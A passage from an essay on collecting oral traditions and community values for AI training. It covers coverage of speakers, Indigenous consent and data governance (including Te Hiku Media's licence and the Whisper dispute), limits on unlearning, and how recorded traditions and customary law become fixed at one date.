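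The paper only proposes the companion collection. Its authors did not build it or train a model on it, so they did not measure how much a model would change. They concede that the work would be expensive at the scale of machine learning, that companies have little commercial reason to do it, and that selective collecting gives power to the people who select. Scale looks like the hardest of these problems. A few thousand hours of carefully chosen interviews would be a tiny fraction of a modern pretraining corpus, though they could have much more influence in post-training, or in a collection that a model searches before it answers.

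Archival scholars have replied that these lessons neglect provenance, the idea on which archives rest. Provenance is the account of who made a record, when, for whom and under what conditions. Archivists traditionally keep one creator's papers together and in their original order, because a letter is easier to understand alongside the letter it answers. Many now count more people as a record's creators. For example, the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes Steinbruck, his employer the North West Company, the Aboriginal people who wrote on birchbark, the Aboriginal woman he married, the family that kept the journal and the editors who published it in 1999.

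AI developers who trace the origins of data usually want to find a single rights holder who can give them a licence. This would miss most of what matters about a Ju/'hoan folktale, including who told it, which anthropologist asked for it and which transcriber tidied it up. The scholars also doubt that a standard form can fix the problem, because somebody has to be trained and paid to interpret the material. Their reply strengthens the original proposal more than it undermines it. A mission statement can lead a corpus to include the account of a niece who disagrees with her uncle, and provenance records let readers tell her words from his.

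### A coverage grid

Collectors can check their choices with a table that has a row for each speaker and a column for each kind of speech. *Audio responsibilities in endangered languages documentation and archiving* reproduces a list that could supply the columns. The list sorts speech into interaction, explanation, performance and teaching, and includes insults, consultations and laments as well as stories.

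In a hypothetical fishing community, the elders teach that anyone with a wage must give to any relative who asks. Most of the wage earners are under 25 and work at a cannery. A team has recorded 200 hours there, a large collection for a small language.

| Hours recorded | Tales and ceremonies | Life stories | Explanations | Public meetings | Everyday talk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 55 | 62 | 34 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 126 |
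| Women over 55 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 44 |
| Men 25–55 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Women 25–55 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Men under 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Women under 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 59 | 37 | 12 | 9 | 200 |

Now suppose that somebody openly questions the rule once in every two hours of everyday talk, once in every four hours of meetings and once in every fifty hours of anything else. The expected number of challenges on tape is the hours in each column multiplied by the rate for that column:

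9 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/4 + 179 × 1/50 ≈ 11

With only eleven challenges in 200 hours, the rule would look almost unquestioned. Speakers under 25, who have the most reason to question it, account for only two hours. Their expected number of challenges is about one half, so there is a good chance that the archive contains none from them. Talk and meetings together should yield seven or eight challenges, but if the team translates only 48% of them, the rate Drayton found for interactive recordings, people who don't know the language will be able to understand fewer than four.

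With the same 200 hours, the team could have raised the expected number of challenges from about 11 to about 25 by recording 30 fewer hours of older men's tales and 30 more of everyday talk among people under 55. Transcribing the everyday talk would have cost more, and the community would have lost some tales it may care about, so the best mix depends on what the record is for.

The rates here are invented, and a real team would have to estimate them by asking people from each group what they argue about and where. The team would have to choose the rows with the same care, since this grid would not show a split between two churches, or between families who own boats and those who don't. The grid also leaves out the setting, and young men may talk about their wages differently on the cannery bus than at their grandfather's table. An empty cell needs a note explaining why it is empty, such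 as whether nobody asked the women under 25 or they said no.

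## Obtaining consent and settling who controls the record

A woman may let a linguist record her chatting on the bus and still object ten years later when a company uses the tape to train a model that talks the way she does. She agreed to let one person study her speech. Training a model is a different use, usually by people she has never met, and she can't know what the model will be used for.

It also affects people who weren't on the bus. A model that learns from her tape learns a little about how everyone in the village talks, and if she described a ceremony that belongs to one clan, it may learn that too. She can accept risks to her own voice and reputation, but she can't give away the clan's ceremony or accept, on everyone's behalf, a chatbot that speaks their language badly. For those, a collector needs the community's consent, given by whoever its members recognise as entitled to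 decide. The collector still needs her consent as well, because a council that releases her tape against her wishes wrongs her even if it follows its own rules.

### Tapes made for research

Consent and control are hardest to settle for tapes that linguists and anthropologists made decades ago. Many of the speakers have died, and any written consent they gave was probably for research. The copyright may belong to the researcher or a university. Yet communities and developers often want these recordings most, because the speakers grew up before a larger language replaced theirs at home.

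If archives waited for proof of consent, they would lock away tapes that some speakers made for their grandchildren to hear, but assuming consent until somebody objected would favour whoever asked the fewest people. Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, writes that learned old people "shied away" from having their voices recorded, so it is unsafe to assume that someone who agreed to a tape would have agreed to anything else.

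The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's library holds Ken Hale's papers, which include tapes of Indigenous languages. MIT Libraries' *Libraries Digitize Indigenous Language Recordings* describes how staff formed an advisory group that included speakers and linguists, and began contacting the communities recorded on the tapes. They are asking each community how to describe the tapes, whether to return the originals, who has rights to the content and who should have access. The work is slow, and the library had to digitise the tapes before many of these questions were answered.

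How much proof an archive needs should depend on how the record will be used. To send a copy to a speaker's grandchildren, the archive needs to do little more than find them. Before it lets anyone train a model that strangers can download, it should have a decision from both the family and the community.

### What the principles bind anyone to do

Most guidance starts from *free, prior and informed consent*, a standard in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). Consent is free if people can refuse without pressure, such as a threat to withdraw a grant. It is prior if they decide before the work starts and have time to do so in their own way. It is informed if they know who wants the material, what for and at what risk, in a language they use comfortably. They may also set conditions on their consent. Article 31 of the Declaration adds a right to "maintain,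 control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, including oral traditions. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it has legal force only where a country has written it into law, and it places no direct duty on a company that trains models.

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, can get access to it wherever it is, and keeps physical possession of it or chooses who does. Researchers have to follow OCAP if they have signed an agreement that includes it, or if a funder or ethics board requires it, but a company that copies a website has signed no such agreement.

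The *CARE* principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply to Indigenous peoples everywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote them as a counterpart to the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Scientists can follow FAIR fully and still share material that the community it came from wanted to keep private. CARE, too, binds only people who have adopted it or whose contracts include it.

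*Traditional Knowledge labels* are notices attached to a record. A label might explain that only women should hear a song, or that people tell a story only in winter. Local Contexts, the organisation behind the labels, explains in *TK Licenses* that it began in 2008 with licences modelled on Creative Commons, the standard licences for sharing work freely. Its partner communities soon pointed out that they often did not hold the copyright in recordings of their own people, which was a more urgent problem. Only a rights holder can grant a licence, but a community can write a label for a tape that somebody else owns. However, ignoring a label breaks no law, and a crawler that copies a transcript may leave the label behind.

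### Te Hiku Media and its speech models

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, has made the best-documented attempt to keep control of the record while building AI tools. The station belongs to the area's five iwi, or tribes, and began broadcasting in te reo Māori, the Māori language, in 1990. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) recounts how an 1867 law made English the only language of instruction for Māori children, and how schools later beat pupils for speaking te reo. After Māori moved to the cities in the twentieth century, the share who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

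Te Hiku's history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes how the station broadcast interviews with elders and how staff taped important community meetings. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met at a marae, a communal meeting place, and approved the station's move into digital work. About 84% of the tribes' members lived elsewhere and could hear the archive only if it went online. YouTube's and Facebook's terms would have given those companies rights over the archive, so the station launched its own platform in 2014.

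Next, Te Hiku wanted to publish interviews with very old speakers alongside transcripts that learners could click on. Few people knew te reo well enough to transcribe the interviews, and a program could learn to do it only from speech that someone had already transcribed. Many learners could read te reo aloud better than they could write down what they heard, so the team instead wrote sentences that covered the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them.

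The team turned the recording into a competition between community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, with a prize of $5,000. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. According to the Pulitzer Center, people took part largely because they trusted Te Hiku to guard the recordings while the contributors kept ownership. Consent was also unusually clear, because everyone who read a sentence knew that it would train a speech recogniser.

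The first model, which used free software from Mozilla, was 86% accurate. Since then the team has had its experts transcribe and check audio from the archive. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data has grown from about 400 hours to 5,000. The model's word error rate has fallen from 27% to 10%. This rate is

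(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words the model gets wrong, *D* the number it drops, *I* the number it adds and *N* the number actually spoken.

Te Hiku does not judge a model by its error rate alone. In its region, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. One new version had a better error rate but wrote such words as nonsense. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the *h* sound and the letter *h*. It held the version back, added about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech, and released the model once its language experts were satisfied. The people who would have encountered the mistake every day had the power to stop the release, whereas a company serving a hundred languages might never have noticed it.

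*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes the test set behind these figures. The set gives most weight to four native speakers born before 1930, and also covers younger speakers and people who switch between Māori and English. The team criticises a popular multilingual test, FLEURS, whose Māori section appears to have only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. Te Hiku's model got worse on FLEURS as it improved on the elders' speech. The team keeps its own test private to protect the community's control of its data, so outsiders have to take the 10% figure largely on trust. It invites people working on Māori speech recognition to collaborate.

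### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku manages its recordings and tools under a *Kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. It treats itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. It grants access according to Māori custom, and any benefit must return to the people the data came from. It does not release the data openly, reasoning that most Indigenous people lack the money and training to profit from open resources, so open release mostly helps companies that already have both. Te Hiku has itself benefited from open software from Mozilla and Nvidia. Using that software is consistent with guarding the recordings, since its developers chose to share it, but Te Hiku's models would have been much harder to build if everyone had guarded their work.

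The licence has several versions. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload audio to its transcription tool remain guardians of that audio, but nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise, a company could feed in old broadcasts and train a rival model on the transcripts. Another version covers Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. Recordings stay on the learner's phone unless the learner chooses to share them. If they are shared, Te Hiku becomes guardian of the recordings and the scores the app gave them, and may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

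In 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. Its use has since spread a little. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* names it as the default licence for Māori cultural content at a New Zealand government lab, with Te Hiku's permission. No court has settled how much protection it gives.

### The objection to Whisper

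In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free model for speech recognition trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten-day campaign. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment.

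In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) replied for Te Hiku. They asked where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make a new work from it and release that work openly (reposted in Willison, 2023). Their complaint is about authority as well as quality, so a more accurate Whisper would not answer it. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that such tools could "absolutely assist" in reviving languages, but that Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant speaks Māori. He feared that companies would sell the language back to people whose grandparents were punished for speaking it.

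A person who speaks on the radio agrees to let people listen, but not necessarily to let a company train AI on the recording. People who make their work freely available can reply that Whisper cost Māori users nothing and that some of the audio was probably public already, but neither point shows that the speakers agreed to training. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, told Context that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or to give them access to it.

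Taiuru, who is Māori and shares the worry about data, calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their own language. Taiuru's examples are a Māori dictionary that charges its users, and Māori who coined terms for phones and printers but did not share them. Taiuru thinks nobody complains until a Māori business is threatened. If Taiuru is right, a people that wants to control its data needs rules for its own companies as well as for foreign ones.

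### When a people disagrees

In northern Norway, a group at the university in Tromsø builds spell-checkers, keyboards and other tools for Sámi languages. About half of its members are Indigenous. *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?* (Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell, 2025) explains that small languages have very little data and few people who can produce more, so developers badly need access to what exists. Yet some Indigenous communities don't want to share any data. The group publishes all its own material openly unless copyright or privacy prevents it.

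The group thinks people refuse mainly because of history. If nothing good has come of dealing with colonisers so far, they reasonably expect nothing good now. The group concludes that FAIR depends on CARE, so scientists should not share data when doing so would damage the language community. But CARE gives authority to the people concerned, and Sámi disagree among themselves. Some would share everything and others nothing, and they are also divided over whether AI will rescue their language or destroy it. The group thinks researchers should explain the consequences of each choice and leave the decision to the community.

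Trosterud and colleagues also argue that Indigenous people should help choose research topics but should not be able to suppress findings they dislike. The same limit on community control is useful for a record of values. A council may reasonably close a sacred song to outsiders. But if it can also remove a young woman's interview because she criticises the elders, it can use its control of the record to silence her.

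The Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence (DAILP) publishes Cherokee manuscripts with translations. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article about the archive, connects the new scraping bots to an older extractive style of language documentation. The archive protects its material mainly by controlling what it publishes. According to DAILP's *Culturally Sensitive Information*, Cherokee community members choose the documents, approve everything that appears and decide what to leave untranslated. The archive does not publish sensitive material. This keeps that material away from crawlers, but it doesn't stop them from copying the pages the community chose to share with learners.

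The Cherokee Nation's *Data Sovereignty and Governance Task Force* (2025) page offers an AI policy for the tribe and a report with recommendations on AI and data. Running Wolf says that tribal governments in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them, where most scraping happens.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (June 2026), the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, joins the Endangered Languages Project and the researcher Aidan Pine in objecting to Meta's use of the New Testament recordings described earlier. They write that Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada, apparently against the terms of the organisation that supplied the recordings. Meta released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission, and its own researchers reported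 that they had not consulted the communities.

The Council and Pine also warn about fabricated language material. Sellers have put AI-generated vocabulary books on Amazon under the names of nonexistent authors, and federal emergency services in the United States sent out garbled, apparently AI-translated text in Alaska Native languages. When a language has very few fluent speakers, hardly anyone can spot the errors. The Council and Pine want companies to obtain consent throughout a project and again before any release, and to leave ownership of data and models entirely to the community. They also ask how a company checks that the speakers it works with have authority to share what they know. The same question applies to collectors, and a community can find it just as hard to answer.

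### What an agreement has to settle

"Use for AI" is too vague for an agreement because it covers uses that people may feel very differently about. A search tool can find a passage on a tape and play it. A speech recogniser learns to transcribe speech. A general chatbot absorbs the words into its weights and may use them in answers to anybody. Synthetic voices need particular care because they can make a dead grandmother seem to say things she never said. The Waikato Herald quotes Keegan, who helped build a Māori voice for one dialect, as saying that people close to the speaker struggled to tell the copy from the original.

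In September 2024, RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, announced terms for supplying recordings for Te Hiku's tools. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed. The agreement also requires a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and names no longer in use. Such a review is worth copying because it makes the developer show that the recordings improved the tools.

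Whoever holds the originals can in practice overrule everyone else, so an agreement should specify who keeps them. The technologist Amber Craig told a summit in November 2026 that people at Papawai Marae, in the Wairarapa region, were working out how to recover data about their land and host it there. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports her argument that companies otherwise take the value abroad and sell it back. Local custody also has risks, such as floods, theft and reliance on one overworked administrator, so a second copy should be kept elsewhere.

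Keepers can also fail, since a company may go bankrupt and sell its data, or a grant may end. New Zealand's government funded Te Hiku's language platform for seven years from 2020, a long grant that will soon run out. An agreement should name a successor and require it to accept the same terms.

The answers can differ within one recording. On an invented tape from the fishing community, made in 1974, a widow spends 31 minutes explaining why she stopped giving her cannery wages to her late husband's brothers. She spends the last 9 minutes singing a mourning song that belongs to her clan. She died in 1991, and the university that owns the tape has consulted her granddaughter, the clan and the village council.

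| Question | The widow's account | The mourning song |
|---|---|---|
| Who may listen? | Anyone in the community, and others on request | Clan members |
| May software transcribe it? | Yes, on the community's own computer | No |
| May a search tool quote it? | Yes, with her name and the year | No |
| May it train a speech recogniser? | Yes, if the community runs it | No |
| May it train a synthetic voice? | No | No |
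| May it train a general chatbot? | Not now; ask again in five years | No |
| Who holds it? | The village cultural centre, with a copy at the university | The centre, with a sealed copy at the university |
| Who may correct it? | Granddaughter and council may add dated notes; nobody may cut it | The clan may add notes |
| Who may withdraw it? | The granddaughter, after hearing the council | The clan |
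| What happens to trained models? | The community stops using the tape at once and retrains without it within a year | None should exist; the centre must report any it finds |
| Who benefits? | Any fees pay young people to transcribe more tapes | Nobody may charge for it |
| What if the centre closes? | A named archive takes over on the same terms | The tape's song section goes to the clan |

The ban on cutting the widow's account matters most if descendants of her brothers-in-law sit on the council. They can add a note giving their side, and later readers will learn that the family disagreed about wages. The granddaughter could still withdraw the whole account, which would remove rare evidence of a woman challenging the rule. A collector may regret that, but few people would agree to record such accounts without a real right to withdraw them.

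### Why a trained model can't simply give a recording back

An archive can withdraw a tape by locking it away. Once a model has trained on the tape, withdrawal is much harder. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps, roughly

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *g*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ is the set of weights at step *t*, *x*ₜ the batch of data the model sees at that step, *g* the direction in which the error on that data grows fastest, and *η* a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the widow's account was in batch 500. It changed the weights at step 501, and every later change depended on the weights at that point. Nobody can subtract her contribution at the end, because it has influenced all the steps that followed.

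The only certain way to remove a tape from a model is to retrain it from a point before the tape was used. Developers can reduce the retraining by splitting the data into, say, twenty parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. They then have to retrain only one model to remove a tape. But each model learns from less data, so the answers usually get worse. Developers can also train a finished model to stop producing particular material. This is quick, but the information may remain in the weights, and further training sometimes brings it back.

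A model's size greatly affects whether its owner can promise to retrain it without a withdrawn recording. Te Hiku's model has 120 million weights, against 1,550 million in the large versions of Whisper, and general chatbots are far larger still. A community that keeps a small model and a list of the recordings behind each version can realistically promise to retrain. A large company could make the same promise only for its next model. If it has published the weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper, nobody can recall the copies on computers it doesn't control. If a family might later want a recording back, letting a model search it is much safer than letting a model train on it.

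### What a website can do by itself

Much of the record is already online without any agreement on its use. The usual way to object is a file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should not fetch. Crawlers can ignore this request. It also applies only to future visits to that site, so it doesn't cover copies of the same story on other sites or copies that crawlers took earlier. Whoever runs the website decides what to put in the file, and that may be a university or a missionary society rather than the people in the recordings.

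*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured how quickly sites had begun to restrict AI crawlers, using an audit of about 14,000 web domains behind popular training corpora. In the year from spring 2023, sites came to use robots.txt files to bar AI crawlers completely from at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used corpus, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of C4. The audit could not show how far developers complied with these restrictions.

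Those figures are now out of date, and some of the requests have become harder to ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began to block known AI crawlers by default on new sites. A blocked crawler gets no page, although one disguised as an ordinary visitor may still get through. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same month, commit to obeying robots.txt. Meta declined to sign. Neither measure lets a community allow transcription but forbid voice copying, and neither affects what developers had already collected. The Sámi group at Tromsø thinks that big companies already have its texts, and would rather work on limiting the harm and using whatever good comes of it.

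Stronger blocking can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A small archive that blocks every unfamiliar program may block a library's preservation crawler, or a search tool that would have helped young people in its own community find the recordings.

### Six arrangements and what they cost

Refusal protects secrets better than anything else, and a people needs nobody's permission to withhold material it still controls. But refusal can harm the people's own members. According to Te Hiku's history, communities sometimes withhold knowledge from their own people too, which stops it from being passed down. Refusal also doesn't stop a model from answering questions about a people. If the Ju/'hoansi withheld every tape, a chatbot would still answer from the English summaries that outsiders wrote, and would have nothing to correct those summaries with.

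A community-run model keeps the data and the decisions under the community's control, but few communities can build one. Te Hiku had a large archive and thousands of people willing to read aloud for recordings, and te reo Māori is close enough to English in its alphabet and sounds for existing tools to work. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has only about a dozen speakers, and a single Makah word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. Communities can help each other. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from the Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy in a related language with only tens of hours of recordings. But people mostly use the software already on their phones, and a community model can be included there only through a deal with a large company.

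A restricted licence makes such deals possible. The community lets a named developer use named recordings for a stated purpose, and can refuse everyone else. It then has to read proposals, check what the developer does and be willing to sue. Even Te Hiku, which is better equipped than most, warns in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team can't respond to every request it receives. A licence also doesn't bind a company that never asked for one.

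A shared data commons lets many communities pool recordings under common rules and split the cost of storage and legal advice. Running Wolf has suggested a cooperative that would also pay them. Whether a commons protects its members depends on its rules. In 2022 anybody could download the voices donated to Mozilla's Common Voice and use them for any purpose, though Mozilla was exploring a licence closer to Te Hiku's. Stricter rules again raise the question of who decides, this time among peoples who may want different things. A large member could easily outvote a village that wants its funeral songs left out.

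A government can pay for a national model that no small community could build, and can require public broadcasters to contribute to it. It will tend to start with the national language. In Tanzania that would be Swahili, which already threatens smaller languages there. A national model can also fail speakers of minority dialects. A model of te reo Māori could score well on average and still transcribe the northern word *hakarongo* as nonsense, and northern children might conclude that their grandparents spoke incorrectly. Some peoples also trust the government least of all, because it ran the schools that punished children for speaking their language.

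Open release brings the most users, and it may be the only way to attract any for a language with few programmers. The Sámi tools exist partly because a university group shares nearly everything it makes. But once the material is released, anyone can use it for anything, including making a synthetic voice of someone's late uncle, and the community can't take it back.

This is a reason to start with tighter terms, since a community can open a closed tape later but can't undo its release. Delay is also risky, because the last fluent speakers have limited time left for this work. Once they have died, nobody may be able to explain who the widow's brothers-in-law were or why the neighbours took her side.

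## Recording a living tradition without fixing it at one date

The widow would probably have told her story differently to her sister, or to the same linguist ten years later. The tape holds only one telling, and once people forget the others, they may take it for the tradition itself and start using it to correct living speakers. The anthropologist Jack Goody, who began recording in northern Ghana in 1949, saw something like this happen to a text he had published.

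### A recitation with no original

The Bagre is a secret association among the LoDagaa of north-west Ghana. Its members recite a long work, also called the Bagre, when they initiate newcomers. The work has two parts: the White Bagre, which mostly goes through the ceremonies in order, and the Black Bagre, which is about how the world and human culture began. In 1949 Benima Dagarti dictated a version to Goody, who took about ten days to write it down and published it in 1972.

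Goody and Gandah describe in *The Third Bagre* (2002) how they went back in 1970 with a tape recorder. It was the wrong season for the ceremonies, so Kum Gandah, who came from the same settlement, had to persuade his relatives to perform anyway. Goody, who was not initiated, sat in a nearby hut with the recorder. Some members had doubts about reciting the section reserved for funerals, and people later blamed misfortunes on the event. The two men later recorded versions at real ceremonies. The table gives the length of each version in lines, which are short rhythmic phrases with one or two strong stresses.

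| Recorded | Place and setting | White Bagre | Black Bagre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Birifu, dictated to Goody | 6,133 | 5,515 |
| 1970 | Birifu, performed out of season | 3,940 | 5,764 |
| About 1979 | Gomble, at a ceremony | 1,204 | 2,781 |
| 1979 | Biro, at a ceremony | None published | 1,646 |

The ideas changed as well as the length. In the 1949 version, one of the first two men visits heaven, where God shows him the creation of a child. Beings of the wild teach people much of what they know. In the 1970 version, God and the beings of the wild hardly matter, and people invent their own culture. At Lawra, ten miles from Birifu, members perform much the same ceremonies but recite a 3,724-line story of how their clan reached the area. The Black Bagre is almost missing there, though Goody thought this was partly because his equipment had failed. People from both places regard both as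 the same Bagre and may attend each other's performances.

These versions differ in place, speaker and setting as well as date, so they don't show how fast the Bagre changes. But the same speaker, the headman of Biro, recited the Black Bagre at Gomble and again at Biro a few days later, and the second version was 41% shorter. The order of the ceremonies is much steadier. Participants know it and soon correct anyone who gets it wrong. In some other traditions, everything must be repeated exactly, as when Brahmins learn Vedic hymns syllable by syllable. A collector therefore needs to ask which parts people think must stay the same.

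Goody and Gandah report that at least some literate LoDagaa came to treat the 1972 book as the model for the Bagre. Goody could easily have met a different speaker first and published a very different book. A language model trained only on the 1972 book would present the visit to heaven as what the LoDagaa believe about creation.

### Seven sons, then five

Goody's other well-known example comes from Gonja, a state in northern Ghana made up of several divisions. The chiefs of some divisions took turns ruling the whole state. People explained this with a story that the founder, Ndewura Jakpa, had conquered the land and put his sons in charge of its divisions. Goody and Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, write that when the story was first recorded, around 1900, Jakpa had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler. Two of these divisions disappeared around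 then. One was merged into a neighbouring division because its rulers had supported an invader, and the other was lost when the British redrew its boundaries. Sixty years later, people telling the story gave Jakpa five sons and did not mention the founders of the two missing divisions.

"The Consequences of Literacy", by Jack Goody and Ian Watt, argues that stories passed on by word of mouth serve to justify present arrangements. People adjust these stories to the present without noticing, because they have no older text to compare them with. Once somebody writes a story down, the adjustments become visible and can look like errors. The Tiv of Nigeria, for example, settled court disputes by citing family trees about twelve generations deep. British administrators wrote the family trees down, and forty years later their successors were still using the lists, while the Tiv insisted that they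 were wrong. The officials could not believe that people who didn't read had a more accurate account of the past than the files. Neither side realised that the Tiv had to keep revising the family trees as families grew, split and moved.

The Gonja example is less clear-cut than it first appears, partly because the later count of sons rests on Goody's unpublished notes from 1956 and 1957. Gonja also had written history long before the British came. The archaeologist Colin Flight, in *The Settlement-Mounds of Central Gonja*, relies on a chronicle of about 1751 that gives the first king a different name and has a later king divide the country among his brothers. Flight concludes that the Jakpa story in its current form is fairly recent and compresses about a century and a half of events into one man's life. He adds that the number of divisions eligible for the kingship has varied. This supports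 the idea that people reshape their founding stories, but it also suggests that they can do so even when they have a written chronicle. Modern Ghana's *The Gonja And Wala Alliance* (2023), an opinion article and so weak evidence, still names one of the missing sons, a seventh whose division is no longer part of Gonja.

Esther and Jack Goody later questioned how such texts are made. At Damongo, drummers play Gonja history in an old form of the language that few people understand, so a transcriber has to decide what the drums mean. *Creating a text* (1992) compares a passage published by the Gonja historian J. A. Braimah with one that Esther Goody worked out with the drummers in 1964–65. The two readings differ, and Braimah's supports a particular view of Gonja's past. The criticism concerns the drum histories rather than the story of the sons, but it applies to any transcript that doesn't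 show the transcriber's choices.

Once such a text is in print, people can use it against each other. *Political Anthropology of History* (Skalník, 2014) describes interest groups in nearby Nanun that reinterpret or even falsify the past by citing published works, whatever their merit. Published texts there increasingly compete with what people say from their own knowledge.

### When the old rule has the force of law

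An outdated record does more harm when a judge has to follow it. South African courts apply customary law, the rules communities have developed for themselves on matters such as inheritance and chieftaincy. Colonial officials wrote many of these rules down, often after consulting older men. The Natal code of Zulu law, binding from 1891, treated women as lifelong minors under a man's guardianship. Families kept changing how they lived, but a magistrate could look up the code far more easily than he could find out what they did. South African lawyers now distinguish this official customary law from *living* customary law, the rules people actually follow.

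In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the Constitutional Court had to decide whether a community could change its own rule. The Valoyi, a Tsonga-speaking people in Limpopo province, had passed the chieftaincy from father to son. When their chief Fofoza Nwamitwa died in 1968, his eldest child, Tinyiko Shilubana, could not succeed him because she was a woman, so his brother Richard became chief. In 1996 the royal family decided that the new constitution had made women equal to men, so a daughter could inherit. The next year the community's council agreed that Shilubana should succeed Richard. Richard accepted this at first but later withdrew his support. After he died in 2001, his son Sidwell claimed the position under the old rule, and two lower courts sided with him.

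The Constitutional Court ruled for Shilubana. Under an older legal test, a custom counted only if people had followed it uniformly for a long time. The court rejected that test for customary law because it would never let a community validly adopt a new practice. It held that judges should consider both past practice and what the community does now. They must respect the community's right to develop its own law, and weigh this against legal certainty and the protection of people's rights. The constitution expressly allows traditional authorities to amend their customs. The Valoyi authorities had done so to bring their rule into line with equality, and the absence of earlier female chiefs could not invalidate the change.

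Sidwell Nwamitwa's side still had a serious point, because the royal family and the council had announced the new rule before anybody had lived under it. It could look more like a decree than a custom that had evolved. Courts also need to know what the law is, and they can't reopen every succession whenever a family changes its mind. But the court accepted that the recognised authorities could make this change. A record keeper has less need to settle the matter, but should note who made a change, who opposed it and whether people then followed it. An accurate account of Valoyi succession written in 1990 would mislead anyone who relied on it for the law after 2008.

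### Heritage on a list

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, included change in its definition of living heritage. Its 2003 convention describes practices such as rituals, crafts and storytelling as "constantly recreated" by the communities that hand them down. In 2015, UNESCO also endorsed ethical principles under which authenticity should not become an obstacle to keeping such heritage going.

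The same convention also set up lists. To get a practice listed, a government submits a form, photographs and a short film, all of which show the practice at one moment. The folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett has argued that listing changes how people relate to what they do, since they begin to perform it *as heritage*. Dancers who know that officials and tourists have seen the film have a reason to keep dancing as they did in it. But governments have to report back on listed practices every few years, and the attention that listing brings can help a struggling practice survive.

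UNESCO does not welcome every change in the traditions it lists. In 2010 it listed the carnival in the Belgian town of Aalst, where groups build new floats each year to mock whoever they like. It removed the carnival from the list in 2019, after floats with antisemitic caricatures appeared. UNESCO was surely right not to honour those floats, but an archive that left out those years would give a false record of the carnival.

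In October 2026 UNESCO held a session on AI and living heritage. Heritage lists have long had the problem of fixing a tradition at one date, and AI systems make this problem harder. Anyone can check the date of a list entry, but the date is easily lost once a model blends the entry with older accounts.

### How far behind the models are

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well AI models follow changes in a society's values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used the World Values Survey, in which samples of people in many countries answer the same questions every few years. They selected 40 countries that had each been surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023, and ten questions on subjects such as national pride and whether children should learn obedience. The answers place each country on a map with two axes. One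 runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance, participation and self-expression.

The researchers asked four models what percentage of people would choose each answer. They asked about adults in general, then about a named country, and then about that country in the year of each survey. They repeated every question ten times, averaged the results and placed them on the same map.

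When given only a country's name, the models came fairly close to its latest surveyed position, with an average error of 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where a typical country sits 0.40 from the centre. When no country was named, the error was 0.49 to 0.62. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries the models placed worst. Most of these four have plenty of text online, so a lack of data alone may not explain the mistakes.

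To see which date a model's picture fitted best, the team looked for the survey closest to each undated answer. They did this for the 36 countries that had clearly moved on the map. For change over time they used the answers with a year in the question, and calculated

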